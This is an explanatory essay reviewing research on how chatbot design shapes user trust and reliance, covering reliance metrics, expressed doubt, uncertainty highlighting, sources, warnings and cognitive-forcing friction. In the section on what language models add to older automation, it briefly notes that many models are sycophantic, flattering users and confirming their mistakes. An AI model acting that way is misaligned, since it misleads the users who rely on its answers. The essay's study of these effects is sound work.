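# How the design of language models affects user trust, reliance and social inequity

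## What trust and reliance mean and how they are measured

A large language model is a computer program that produces text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT let anyone ask one questions in ordinary language. Many of the answers are right, but some are wrong, and a wrong answer can read as smoothly as a right one, so users have to decide which to accept, which to check and which to ignore. How well they decide depends partly on design, which includes the interface (such as what the screen shows next to an answer and how many clicks it takes to use it) and the model's manner, such as how confident or friendly it sounds. Design can also affect social inequity, because the same product can work better for some groups than for others.

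The terms for misplaced reliance come from research on automation in cockpits, on ships and in factories, where people relied on useful machines either too much or too little. Parasuraman and Riley gave these failures their standard names, misuse and disuse, in 1997. Misuse is over-reliance, in which the operator stops watching the automation or makes bad decisions because of it. Operators who neglect the automation, commonly after false alarms, are showing disuse. Designers often overlook that false alarms can far outnumber true ones when faults are rare. If a fault occurs in one check out of a thousand, and the alarm goes off wrongly in 1% of the healthy cases, the operator will hear about ten false alarms for every true one. Parasuraman and Riley also used the term abuse for when designers and managers automate a task without due regard for the effect on human performance, and they argued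 that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse.

### Trust and reliance

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes cases of people relying on automation too much and too little. Pilots who trusted their autopilot did not take manual control even as it crashed their Airbus A320. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of their benefit.

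To explain such cases, Lee and See separated trust from reliance. They defined trust as an attitude, a person's expectation that a machine or someone else will further that person's aims when the outcome is uncertain and the person could come to harm. Reliance is what the person then does. Trust does not always lead to reliance, because an operator may trust a machine but have no time to engage it, or may find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. People also rely on what they do not trust. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, give the example of a client who distrusts the bank's adviser but still concludes that following the advice is his best option. Eckhardt, Kühl and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of AI Reliance*, imagine a judge who distrusts a program that predicts reoffending but bases a sentence on it anyway, because there is no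 alternative or to shift the responsibility.

Trust is easier to measure than reliance. To measure trust, Schemmer and colleagues had participants rate statements such as "I think I can trust the AI" on a seven-point scale. To measure reliance, a researcher must set up decisions and watch what people do with the advice. The evidence suggests that ratings do not predict behaviour closely enough to replace these observations. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the correlation between people's self-reported reliance on an AI system and how often they followed its advice was 0.425, so the reports accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. Lee and See cite an unexpected result from 1993, in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation caught more of its failures (53.4%) than low scorers did (18.7%). *From Trust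 to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and concluded that ratings of trust do not show whether people rely on a system at the right times.

The goal is for a person's trust to match what the machine can do, which Lee and See called calibration. Over-trust is trust that exceeds the machine's capability, and distrust is trust that falls short of it. They also defined resolution as how finely trust follows differences in capability. Someone who places the same moderate trust in a chatbot's spelling, arithmetic and medical advice may be about right on average but still have poor resolution. Research on language models usually uses calibration in a slightly different sense, to mean how well a person's or model's confidence matches how often that person or model is right.

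Over-reliance means following a system when its answer is wrong, or, as *Overreliance on AI* (Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2022) describes it, users "accepting incorrect AI outputs". Under-reliance means rejecting an answer that is right and would have helped. Appropriate reliance means following the system when it is right and not when it is wrong. Over-reliance is partly explained by automation bias, a tendency to go along with an automated recommendation even when it is wrong or when other information is available.

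Heavy use is not necessarily over-reliance. In *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors*, de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues (2026) surveyed 119 software practitioners, most of whom said they had made language models part of their daily routine because the models saved them time. Some consulted a model before the documentation or a colleague, but still verified its output. These self-reports have the weakness just described, but they show why counting hours or queries is not enough to determine whether someone relies too much on a model.

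A quality-of-service harm occurs when a system works less well for one social group than for another. People who use the system in the same way can then get unequal results. For example, two people might accept every answer they get, but one receives 5 wrong answers in 100 and the other 15 because the model handles the first person's way of writing better. The second person would then act on three times as many errors. An average over all users would not show this difference.

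### What language models add to older automation

Trained operators learn over the years where an aircraft's autopilot fails, whereas a chatbot answers questions on any subject from anyone. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) attribute much of the new difficulty of knowing when to rely on AI to this generality, which can give users the illusion that the system is competent at everything. Users can infer little from a model's good performance on one kind of question about how it will perform on another, and Ibrahim and colleagues cite research in which people struggled to use a model's successes to predict where it would fail.

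Language itself is the other source of trouble. Earlier AI advisers typically gave a label or a number, for example marking a review as fake or a loan as risky. A language model writes fluent prose, often in an assertive tone, with the citations and orderly structure of expert writing. It presents invented facts in the same style as true ones, so readers are liable to mistake polish for reliability. In conversation, models also ask follow-up questions and express sympathy, which leads people to attribute competence and good intentions to them. Lee and See's grounds for trust in automation include its performance, the way it works, and its purpose, meaning the belief that it was built with the user's good in mind. A friendly manner gives users an impression of purpose but no information about performance. Many models are also sycophantic, meaning that they agree with or flatter the user more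 than is warranted, so they may confirm a user's mistakes.

Better models will not necessarily eliminate the problem of over-reliance. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that as a model's output grows more convincing, its remaining errors become harder to notice. They concede that evidence of widespread harm is still limited, and that a system that rarely erred would give users few occasions to over-rely on it. Their argument is reasonable for each remaining error, but it leaves open whether the total harm would rise or fall.

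### Doubting, checking and acting

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) distinguishes between scepticism (recognising that an answer may be wrong or need checking), verification (checking it against another source) and reliance (letting it affect a decision). Suppose an airline's chatbot gives a passenger a wrong answer about refunds. She is sceptical if she suspects the answer is wrong, verifies it if she looks up the policy on the airline's website, and relies on it if it affects whether she buys the ticket. The paper also separates attempting a check from detecting the error, since she may search the website without finding the right page. In a similar real case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere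 on the same website.

None of the steps guarantees the next. People may doubt an answer and still use it, or reject a sound answer without checking it. Most experimenters measure only the last step, reliance. Of the 18 studies that Blanchard and colleagues tabulate, nearly all measure reliance, while six are marked as examining verification and two as examining scepticism. If a study measures only reliance and finds that a warning label reduces it, researchers cannot tell whether users checked more, checked better or only became wary. These possibilities call for different designs. For example, links to sources make checking easier but do little for users who don't think to check.

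### The two-stage advice experiment

Researchers usually measure reliance with a method from psychologists' work on how people take advice from one another. In that work, one person, the "judge", must make a decision, and another, the "advisor", gives advice. When the advisor is an AI system, the participant answers a question alone, sees the system's advice, and then answers again, either keeping or changing the first answer. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used this two-stage procedure.

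Participants answer once before seeing the advice so that researchers can tell whether it made a difference. A participant who saw the advice immediately and agreed with it might have given the same answer unaided. Schemmer and colleagues therefore drop every case in which the first answer already matches the advice and study only the disagreements. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) add in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* that answering first engages paid online participants, who have little stake in the task. Without that step, participants might accept advice out of indifference and inflate the measured over-reliance.

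Where the answer is a number, researchers can measure how far the participant moves. They call this the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Suppose a participant guesses that a jar holds 600 beans, the model suggests 800, and the participant settles on 700. The weight of advice is 100/200, or 0.5. A value of 0 means the participant kept the first guess, and 1 means they fully adopted the advice. The measure becomes unstable when the advice is close to the first guess, because the divisor is then very small. Researchers must also decide how much movement counts as reliance. Bo and colleagues classed 79.7% of their estimation trials as reliance when they counted almost any movement towards the advice, and 32.7% when they required almost full adoption.

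The weight of advice captures influence, good or bad. To judge whether people yield to the right advice, Bo and colleagues, who used the measures to compare three changes to a chatbot's answers, sort the disagreements by whether following the advice would have improved the participant's answer. Two rates result, which they adapted from Schemmer and colleagues:

RLR (relative LLM reliance) = helpful advice followed / all helpful advice

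RSR (relative self-reliance) = unhelpful advice rejected / all unhelpful advice

Under-reliance shows up as a low RLR and over-reliance as a low RSR. Unhelpful advice here includes advice that would merely have failed to improve matters, as when a participant swaps one wrong option in a multiple-choice question for another. Schemmer and colleagues are stricter and count only cases in which the participant's first answer was right. A third figure, the appropriate reliance ratio, combines the two rates:

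ARR = RLR / (1 − RSR)

The ARR is the rate at which people follow good advice divided by the rate at which they follow bad advice. An ARR of 1 means they follow both equally often, and an ARR above 1 means they follow good advice more often.

The ARR can change how a result looks. Schemmer and colleagues asked people to spot fake hotel reviews with the help of a simple text classifier, a much older type of system than today's chatbots. Without explanations, participants kept a correct first answer against wrong advice 71.87% of the time, which the researchers read as a good ability to recognise wrong advice. But participants took up correct advice in only 29.59% of the cases where they needed it. The ARR is therefore about 1.05, which means that participants were mostly reluctant to change their minds and were scarcely more willing to do so when the advice was right than when it was wrong.

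### How a warning can work without improving judgement

The same point applies to design, as an invented example shows. Users disagree with a chatbot on 200 two-option questions, and the chatbot is right on 100 of them. The users follow 70 of the right answers and 50 of the wrong ones. After the company adds a warning that the chatbot makes mistakes, users follow 56 of the right answers and 40 of the wrong ones.

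| | Before the warning | After the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers followed, of 100 | 70 | 56 |
| Wrong answers followed, of 100 | 50 | 40 |
| RLR | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| RSR | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| ARR | 0.70 / 0.50 = 1.4 | 0.56 / 0.40 = 1.4 |

The warning has cut over-reliance by a fifth, but users also accept a fifth fewer good answers, so the ARR is still 1.4 and they are no better at telling good answers from bad. A company that measured only over-reliance could still announce a success. Users' final answers are slightly worse: they were right on 120 of the 200 questions (70 by following good advice, 50 by rejecting bad) and are now right on 116. At these rates, the warning would raise the number of correct answers only if the chatbot were right in fewer than about 42% of the disagreements. It might still be worth having where accepting a wrong answer does much more damage than missing a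 right one, as with the dose of a medicine.

*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the quantity of reliance from its quality. For example, a user might follow 70% of the recommendations from a system that is right on 70% of two-option questions. With this same quantity of reliance, every decision is correct if the user follows only the right recommendations, 58% are correct if the user picks at random which ones to follow, and 40% are correct if the user makes the worst possible choice.

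A score for appropriate reliance can rise without evidence that people have become better at distinguishing right advice from wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations to AI advice raised the overall score by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on the form of the advice. But participants overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without (40.0%), and the effect of explanations on how often they followed the advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice.

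The ARR also has a weakness, which is that it can give a high score to a user who gets almost no use from the system. A user who follows 2 right answers in 100 and 1 wrong one scores 2.0, well above the users in the example, so the ARR needs to be read alongside the RLR and RSR.

### How far the measures carry

Researchers have not agreed on a standard way to measure reliance. Raees and Papangelis found ten studies that measured it by final decisions alone, ten that used rates like those Schemmer and colleagues proposed, and two that looked at how far the technology dominates the person. If a participant and the system make the same mistake and the participant sticks to it, the first approach counts this as over-reliance, while the second excludes it. Twenty of the 22 experiments used lay people or online workers, often on tasks far from their expertise, and seven used simulated AI systems.

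The two-stage procedure is also artificial. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that many real decisions involve no independent first answer, and that people who have given one may anchor on it, which would make them look more self-reliant than they usually are. The procedure suits conversation even less. Someone who drafts a letter with a chatbot over twenty exchanges never faces a single piece of advice to accept or reject, and may adopt the structure, reject a sentence and pick up a phrase without noticing. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest measuring how much of the model's text survives in the final draft, tracking influence from turn to turn, and asking afterwards whether the user achieved their goal. That last question may be the only workable measure for personal advice, where there is no correct answer to check against, but the RLR, RSR and ARR remain the clearest test of whether a design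 has improved judgement on questions of fact.

Designers and researchers hold four main views about how to achieve that improvement. Advocates of transparency would tell users more about each answer, such as its sources and how uncertain it is. Others doubt that people will use such information unprompted, so they would make users think before accepting an answer, for example by asking them to give their own first. A third group would change only how the model talks, so that its confidence and friendliness don't lead people to trust it more than they should. The fourth view is that design should start with the people these systems serve worst, since a remedy that works for the average user may not help them.

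## The case for telling users more about an answer

The argument for transparency is that users misjudge answers because they see little evidence of how reliable those answers are. Someone who accepts a wrong answer as readily as a right one may be reasoning sensibly from what they can see, so the design should provide that evidence. Users could then judge for themselves, without a designer slowing them down.

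Chatbots have also taken away evidence that people used to have. A search engine lists documents that a reader can compare, whereas a chatbot gives a finished answer first and may never show its sources. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) measured this gap in real conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity, recorded up to October 2025. It examined 368,644 answers in which the user went on to respond to a checkable claim or recommendation. While 31.9% of the answers appealed to research, experts or some other authority, only 1.33% contained a written-out web address. Exported conversations preserve sources unevenly, so users may have seen more links than that. Users showed some concern for evidence, since in 28.7% of cases their next message asked for support or disputed the answer.

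### Doubt expressed in words

The simplest way to show uncertainty is to put it into words, as people do. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested this in September 2023 with 404 online workers in the United States, who answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could use any resources they liked. Three of the four groups saw answers presented as coming from a fictional search engine. The researchers had taken these answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, and half were wrong. In one group, half of the answers opened with doubt in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems like…"). In another, the doubt was impersonal ("It's not clear, but it seems like…"). The third group saw answers with no expression of doubt, and the fourth worked without AI.

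| Participants' correct answers | Plain answers | First-person doubt | Impersonal doubt | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was right | 88.5% | 90.2% | 88.7% | 77.9% |
| When the AI was wrong | 33.0% | 47.8% | 40.1% | 64.7% |
| All questions | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |

First-person doubt reduced over-reliance, and participants did no worse overall on the questions the AI got right. This is better than a fall in reliance on all answers. Kim and colleagues had placed the doubt at random, so a hedge carried no information about whether the answer was right. The benefit probably came from what participants did next. In the first-person group, they reported doing their own web search for 34.1% of the hedged answers and 23.0% of the others. People without AI did well on these questions, so encouraging participants to do their own research was likely to help.

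Only the first-person wording made people significantly more accurate than plain answers did, but it did not differ significantly from the impersonal wording. If the two wordings do differ in their effect, it may be because readers attributed the doubt to different causes. About a fifth of the first-person group (20.7%) blamed the system's limits, compared with 7.4% of the impersonal group, who more often cited a hard question or conflicting information. First-person doubt also made people less willing to use the system again (an average rating of 2.91 out of 5, against 3.25 for plain answers), which gives companies a commercial reason to avoid that wording.

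*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that models tested between June and November 2023 included a marker of confidence or doubt in only 5% of answers by default. When explicitly asked for such markers, they included them in 65%.

Hedges that a model adds on request are useful only if they appear where the model is more likely to be wrong. *Navigating the Grey Area* (Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto, 2023) found that, in a popular collection of training text, expressions of uncertainty tended to occur in the answers on question-and-answer websites, and expressions of certainty in the questions. A model trained on such text may therefore hedge because people hedge when they answer questions, regardless of how likely it is to be wrong.

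Later evidence is more favourable, if modest. Blanchard and colleagues describe work in which researchers matched the wording of a model's explanations to its internal confidence, which narrowed the gap between users' confidence and the model's accuracy. In the conversations that Biswas and Lin studied, expressed uncertainty was the only feature of an answer associated with users leaning slightly towards asking for support rather than disputing the answer. The data are observational, so harder questions may have led both the model to hedge and users to ask for support.

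### Highlighting uncertain words

A hedge at the start of a long answer does not show which part is doubtful. Highlighting is meant to solve this by colouring the words about which the model was least certain. A language model writes one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word), and at each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token. Designers can turn these probabilities into a score for each word. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, used this formula:

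uncertainty of a word = 1 − exp(average log-probability of its tokens)

Suppose a word consists of three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8. Averaging their logarithms and converting back gives 0.71, so the word's uncertainty is 0.29. In the researchers' interface, a darker red background meant higher uncertainty. Users could hover over a word to see its score, and could set a threshold below which the colour disappeared.

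However, this score measures how predictable the word was, and a predictable word can be false. *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) separates three kinds of uncertainty that make a word hard to predict: which claim to make next, which synonym to use, and what the fact is. Only uncertainty about the fact matters to someone checking the answer.

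An invented example shows how far apart the two can be. After the words "The treaty was signed in", a model gives "Maastricht" a probability of 0.60, "1992" a probability of 0.30 and "1991" a probability of 0.02. If it writes "1992", simple highlighting will mark the word as doubtful, mainly because the model might have named the place instead. The paper's alternative, claim-conditioned probability, compares the chosen meaning only with other claims of the same type:

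claim-conditioned probability = probability of the chosen meaning / probability of all claims of that type

Here that is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.02), or about 0.94, so the model's uncertainty about the year is low. The year could still be wrong, since a model can give a high probability to a common misconception.

A model can even be right to give its answer a low probability. *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) points out that the right measure of certainty depends on the task, and that in some tasks the model's probabilities should match a known distribution. If a user asks for the roll of a fair die, the model should give each number a probability of one in six, so highlighting the result as uncertain would not reveal a mistake.

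Token-level scores do carry some information, however. In *TokUR* (2025), uncertainty estimates for a small Llama model separated right from wrong answers to school mathematics problems better than chance, although the two groups overlapped. Designers can also highlight something other than the model's uncertainty. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023) compared two ways of marking code suggested by a model. One marked tokens with a probability below 0.694, and the other marked tokens that at least four of six programmers had edited. The researchers chose these thresholds so that both versions coloured about the same amount of code (205 and 203 characters). The second method shows what people needed to change, which is closer to what a user wants to know.

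Villavicencio and colleagues tested how displays of uncertainty affect readers by giving 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of them wrong. One group saw highlighted words marking uncertainty, another saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, and a third saw a diagram of the arguments for and against the answer, each with its own score. A control group saw no uncertainty information. Highlighting was intended to make people more careful, but it increased agreement with the AI. The single score and the diagram did not increase agreement, but they made participants less confident in their own answers. People who saw the diagram also did less checking through links and web searches, apparently because they relied on the scores instead. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy.

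The highlighting result may have occurred because readers took the uncoloured words as approved. However, the comparison cannot isolate the effect of detail, because the three displays differed in how the researchers calculated the uncertainty as well as in how they showed it. Villavicencio and colleagues defend this by arguing that each level of detail needs its own method in practice.

### Explanations and sources

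Chatbots usually add supporting details to their answers, which could help a reader spot an error or make the answer more persuasive. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, call these details an explanation, in the everyday sense of reasons why the answer is correct. They suggest that models explain so much partly because developers train them on human ratings, and people prefer longer answers.

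The researchers first watched 16 people use ChatGPT in June 2024. When its first answer was wrong, participants ended up agreeing with it in 9 of 13 cases. Those who avoided a mistake had often looked at sources or noticed that ChatGPT contradicted itself. To test these features separately, the researchers recruited 308 adults in the United States for an experiment with a fictional assistant called Theta. Each participant answered eight two-option questions, such as whether Brazil has more than two thirds of South America's population. Theta was right on half of them, and its answers came with an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither. Participants could open the sources but were asked not to search elsewhere.

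The researchers got explanations for wrong answers simply by asking ChatGPT why the wrong answer was correct. It wrote a paragraph much like those it gave when asked only the question. The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta.

| Agreement with Theta | Neither | Explanation only | Sources only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
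| Wrong answers | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |

Explanations made participants more likely to agree with Theta's answers, whether right or wrong. Sources made them more likely to agree with right answers and less likely to agree with wrong ones, as advocates of transparency hope. The researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong, and participants given neither explanations nor sources followed wrong answers more often than right ones. With sources alone, participants followed right answers only about five percentage points more often than wrong ones.

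The best design depends on how often the model errs. In the experiment, participants who had only sources were right on 52.6% of questions, slightly more than the 51.5% for those who also had explanations. If the same rates of agreement held for a model that was right 90% of the time, the order would reverse, with users right on 69.2% of questions with sources alone and 74.2% with both. Explanations make users more likely to accept both right and wrong answers, so they help more overall when the model is more accurate, even though they still make each remaining error harder to resist.

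Sources helped partly because participants read them. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't open them. More careful people may have been more likely to open sources, so the links may not account for the whole difference. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, sources also raised participants' average confidence in their own final answers from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale. Theta's links were real and relevant. A product with worse citations could make users just as confident while giving them less chance of finding the error.

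Some explanations contained contradictions that could alert users to a wrong answer. Theta wrongly answered "yes" to a question about Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which put only about half the continent's people in Brazil. Participants agreed with 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it was consistent. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on sources, because only three questions produced contradictions and the researchers had not planted them. Designers cannot rely on a model to contradict itself when it is wrong, but software could look for contradictions and point them out.

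Even a correct explanation does not always help. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 111 novice medical students. Misleading AI explanations made the students' diagnoses less accurate, while correct ones brought no significant improvement over no explanation.

One response is to demand better explanations. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* separates three qualities that people easily confuse. An explanation is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer, plausible if people find it coherent, and useful if it helps them do something, such as make a more accurate decision. A plausible explanation can misdescribe the model's reasoning, and the reader usually has no way to tell. A faithful explanation would help someone who wants to know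 whether a loan program used an applicant's postcode. It would help less with a question about Brazil's population, because a link to population figures is better evidence than a true account of how the model reached its answer.

Reasons also affect which adviser people choose. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) measured the values of 121 people and showed them three AI advisers on eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or keep more time for one's children. For a person who put family first, one adviser recommended declining the promotion because children need a parent's presence. Another also recommended declining it, but because that would leave the parent free for a bigger job later. The third recommended taking it because the money would support the family. Participants preferred the third kind of adviser most often, in 40% of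 choices. It shared their values but recommended the option those values seemed to oppose.

This finding is encouraging in that people wanted more from an adviser than agreement with their decision. But it also means that familiar reasons can make an adviser attractive whatever it concludes. Park and colleagues measured preferences on questions without a correct answer, so their results cannot show whether shared values lead people to accept mistakes. Participants also did not trust an adviser with everything just because they liked its reasons. In later tasks, they rejected all three advisers in 12% of choices about whom to consult and 38% of choices about whom to let act for them.

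### Descriptions of where a system fails

A company can tell users in advance which kinds of question its system gets wrong, instead of commenting on each answer. To do this, it has to test the system on different groups of cases, find where errors cluster and describe the pattern in plain language. For instance, an airline might write that its assistant is reliable on baggage limits but often wrong about refunds on tickets bought through an agent.

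Blanchard and colleagues report that Cabrera and colleagues tried such descriptions in three domains, and that they helped people catch the AI's errors and rely on it more appropriately. This is among the most promising results for transparency, because users can learn from the descriptions when to be careful and, by implication, when they need not be. The evidence is still limited, since Blanchard and colleagues found no study that compared more and less error-prone subjects within one experiment. Nobody has therefore shown that recognising a risky subject is enough to make users more careful about it.

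The method suits an assistant with a narrow purpose better than a general chatbot. An airline can list the subjects its customers ask about, but a chatbot that answers questions on anything has too many weaknesses to describe briefly, and a new version of the model may change them.

### General warnings

The simplest way to tell users more is a notice that applies to every answer. *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) tested the familiar notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." in a randomised trial with 186 fourth-year medical students. Each student read three cases that the researchers had written to fit two diagnoses, and chose one diagnosis for each case. The student then saw an argument for the other diagnosis, attributed to ChatGPT, and could change the answer. Half of the students also saw the notice, displayed prominently.

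Students changed their diagnosis in 15.9% of cases with the warning and 15.3% without it. The paper's title claims more than these figures support. Students in both groups usually kept their first answer, so the warning had little reliance to reduce, as Kıyak and colleagues themselves suggest. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval that runs from less than half the odds of changing to more than double. Because the cases were ambiguous by design, a change of diagnosis was neither a mistake nor an improvement. In this trial, the warning did not make sceptical medical students noticeably more sceptical, but members of the public who accept most of what a chatbot tells them could react differently.

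Models have largely stopped adding warnings to medical answers. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 common health questions to models released between 2022 and 2025. They counted an answer as carrying a disclaimer only if it stated that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model to 12.4% for the 2023 models, 7.5% for the 2024 models and 0.97% for the 2025 models. The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the exact rate of decline means little, but the direction is clear. The paper reports a similar fall for medical images, to 1.05%, but this is hard to reconcile with its figures of 26% to 69% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the four image models of 2025.

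More recent models differ widely in how often they give a disclaimer of this kind. *Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026) collected 35,055 answers to mental health questions from 41 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. About 11% of the answers contained such a disclaimer. Twenty-one models gave one in fewer than 2% of their answers, while Qwen 3.5 Plus did so in 91%. Both teams reached the models through developers' interfaces, so they did not see any notices that consumer apps display around the conversation.

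Models still often advise people to see a doctor, despite the decline in disclaimers. Sharma and colleagues deliberately did not count such advice as a disclaimer, and Flathers and colleagues found advice to consult a professional in 85% of answers, rising to 95% when a patient or carer asked the question. This advice is more useful than a disclaimer because it gives people somewhere to check. But when it accompanies nearly every answer, it cannot help a patient identify a wrong one.

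### Why some cues help more than others

Blanchard and colleagues draw a pattern from results like these. Cues tend to work when they make checking cheaper or direct attention to a particular weakness, and tend to fail when they only remind people that errors are possible. The idea is easy to express as a rule. Checking an answer is worthwhile if

chance that the answer is wrong × harm from acting on it > effort of checking

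A link makes an answer easier to check. Other tools could too, such as the verification website that the researchers Liao and Sundar tested. A description of the model's known failures raises the user's estimate of the chance of error for some questions but not others, while a general warning raises it slightly for all questions, if at all. A fluent explanation lowers the estimate whether or not the answer is right.

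Highlighting seems to be an exception, because it points to particular words but increased agreement. It would fit the pattern if the highlighted words were often not the weak parts of the answer, which we would expect because a word's probability doesn't measure whether a claim is true. The argument diagram is harder to explain, because it pointed to particular steps and people checked less. First-person expressions of doubt sent people to other sources even when researchers had placed them at random, so a cue may not need to be accurate to have this effect, at least during an experiment. Over months of use, people would probably learn to ignore expressions of doubt that were unrelated to errors.

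The pattern is therefore a reasonable guide for designers, but it rests mostly on comparisons between experiments with different tasks and participants. Fewer experiments compare designs directly, although Bo and colleagues did test a disclaimer against highlighting. Designers who follow the pattern also assume that users stop to consider whether an answer is worth checking. In the experiment with Theta, the questions were hard and the sources were one click away, yet 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source.

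## The case for making users think before they accept an answer

Friction is a deliberate step or delay between an answer and its use. Most participants in the experiment with Theta left the sources unopened, which does not surprise advocates of friction, because reading a source takes effort and accepting an answer takes almost none. Information about reliability therefore goes unused just when someone is about to make a mistake. More information cannot fix this, because a user who hasn't wondered whether an answer is right has no reason to look at a confidence score. The design has to make answers harder to accept without thought or easier to check.

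### Cognitive surrender

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) call it cognitive surrender when people adopt an AI system's answer with little scrutiny instead of reasoning for themselves. They distinguish this from cognitive offloading, in which people hand part of a task to a tool, such as a calculator, but keep thinking about the problem.

The two Wharton researchers ran three experiments with a total of 1,372 participants, using seven questions that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. In a famous question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but the right answer is 5 cents. Participants could consult or ignore a chatbot (GPT-4o) beside each question. The researchers used hidden instructions to make it give the right answer to some questions and the tempting wrong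 answer to others, each with a short justification.

In the first experiment, 359 people answered questions in a laboratory, some with access to a chatbot. Those with access opened it on just over half of the questions. When they opened it and its answer was wrong, they gave that answer 79.8% of the time. People without a chatbot answered 45.8% of the questions correctly. People with one answered correctly on 71.0% of the questions where its answer was right and 31.5% of those where it was wrong. Access to the chatbot also raised average confidence from 65.3% to 77.0%, even though about half of its answers were wrong.

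The 79.8% figure overstates the chatbot's influence. The chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people tend to give unaided, and participants without it got more than half of the questions wrong, so some of those who followed it would have made the same mistake alone. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm. Shaw and Nave also infer surrender from the final answer, so they don't distinguish a participant who thought hard and found the chatbot's justification convincing from one who copied its answer. Blanchard and colleagues leave open whether people surrender like this to a company's chatbot when they are trying to get something done.

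Another experiment supports the view better, because it shows that people can be more selective when they have a reason to be. About half of the 450 online participants received 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately after each question whether they were right.

| When participants consulted the chatbot | No incentives or feedback | Incentives and feedback |
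|---|---|---|
| Followed its right answers | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Followed its wrong answers | 80.0% | 57.7% |

Participants given financial incentives and feedback followed more of the chatbot's right answers and fewer of its wrong ones, so they had not simply become warier. But they still did worse when the chatbot was wrong (45.5% correct) than when they had no chatbot (64.2%). Shaw and Nave combined the incentives with the feedback, so their separate effects are unknown. Feedback also gives participants evidence about the chatbot's reliability by showing them when it has misled them, so this part of the result fits the case for transparency too. Outside experiments, users seldom get either incentives or feedback.

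Users who doubt an answer also need time to work out a better one. In the remaining experiment, some participants had only 30 seconds per question. They followed the chatbot's wrong answers about as often as participants without a time limit (72.3% versus 74.6%). But across the three experiments, people under time pressure who rejected a wrong answer usually failed to find the right one.

### Cognitive forcing

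The best-known designs for making users think come from medicine. A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts a clinician at the moment of decision, such as a checklist or a pause before settling on a diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, adapted the idea to AI advice before ChatGPT existed. They tested three designs:

- **Answer first:** participants made their own choice, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their minds.
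- **Wait:** participants saw a message that the AI was processing the image for 30 seconds before the suggestion appeared.
- **Ask for the advice:** participants saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.

The first design is the same as the two-stage procedure researchers use to measure reliance, so many experiments on other designs already include some friction.

The researchers analysed results from 199 participants, who looked at photographs of meals and were asked to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI system gave suggestions with explanations, and identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. The researchers compared the forcing designs with two designs that showed the suggestion immediately, and with no AI. The table covers the first part of the task, picking the ingredient to replace.

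| | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 64% | 48% | n/a |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Correct on all questions | 56% | 57% | 42% |

Forcing users to think before they accepted an answer cut over-reliance by a quarter, and the three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another. But when the AI was wrong, these users still did much worse than people who had never seen its suggestions. On the full decision, which also required choosing the best replacement, over-reliance fell only from 30% to 26%, which could be chance.

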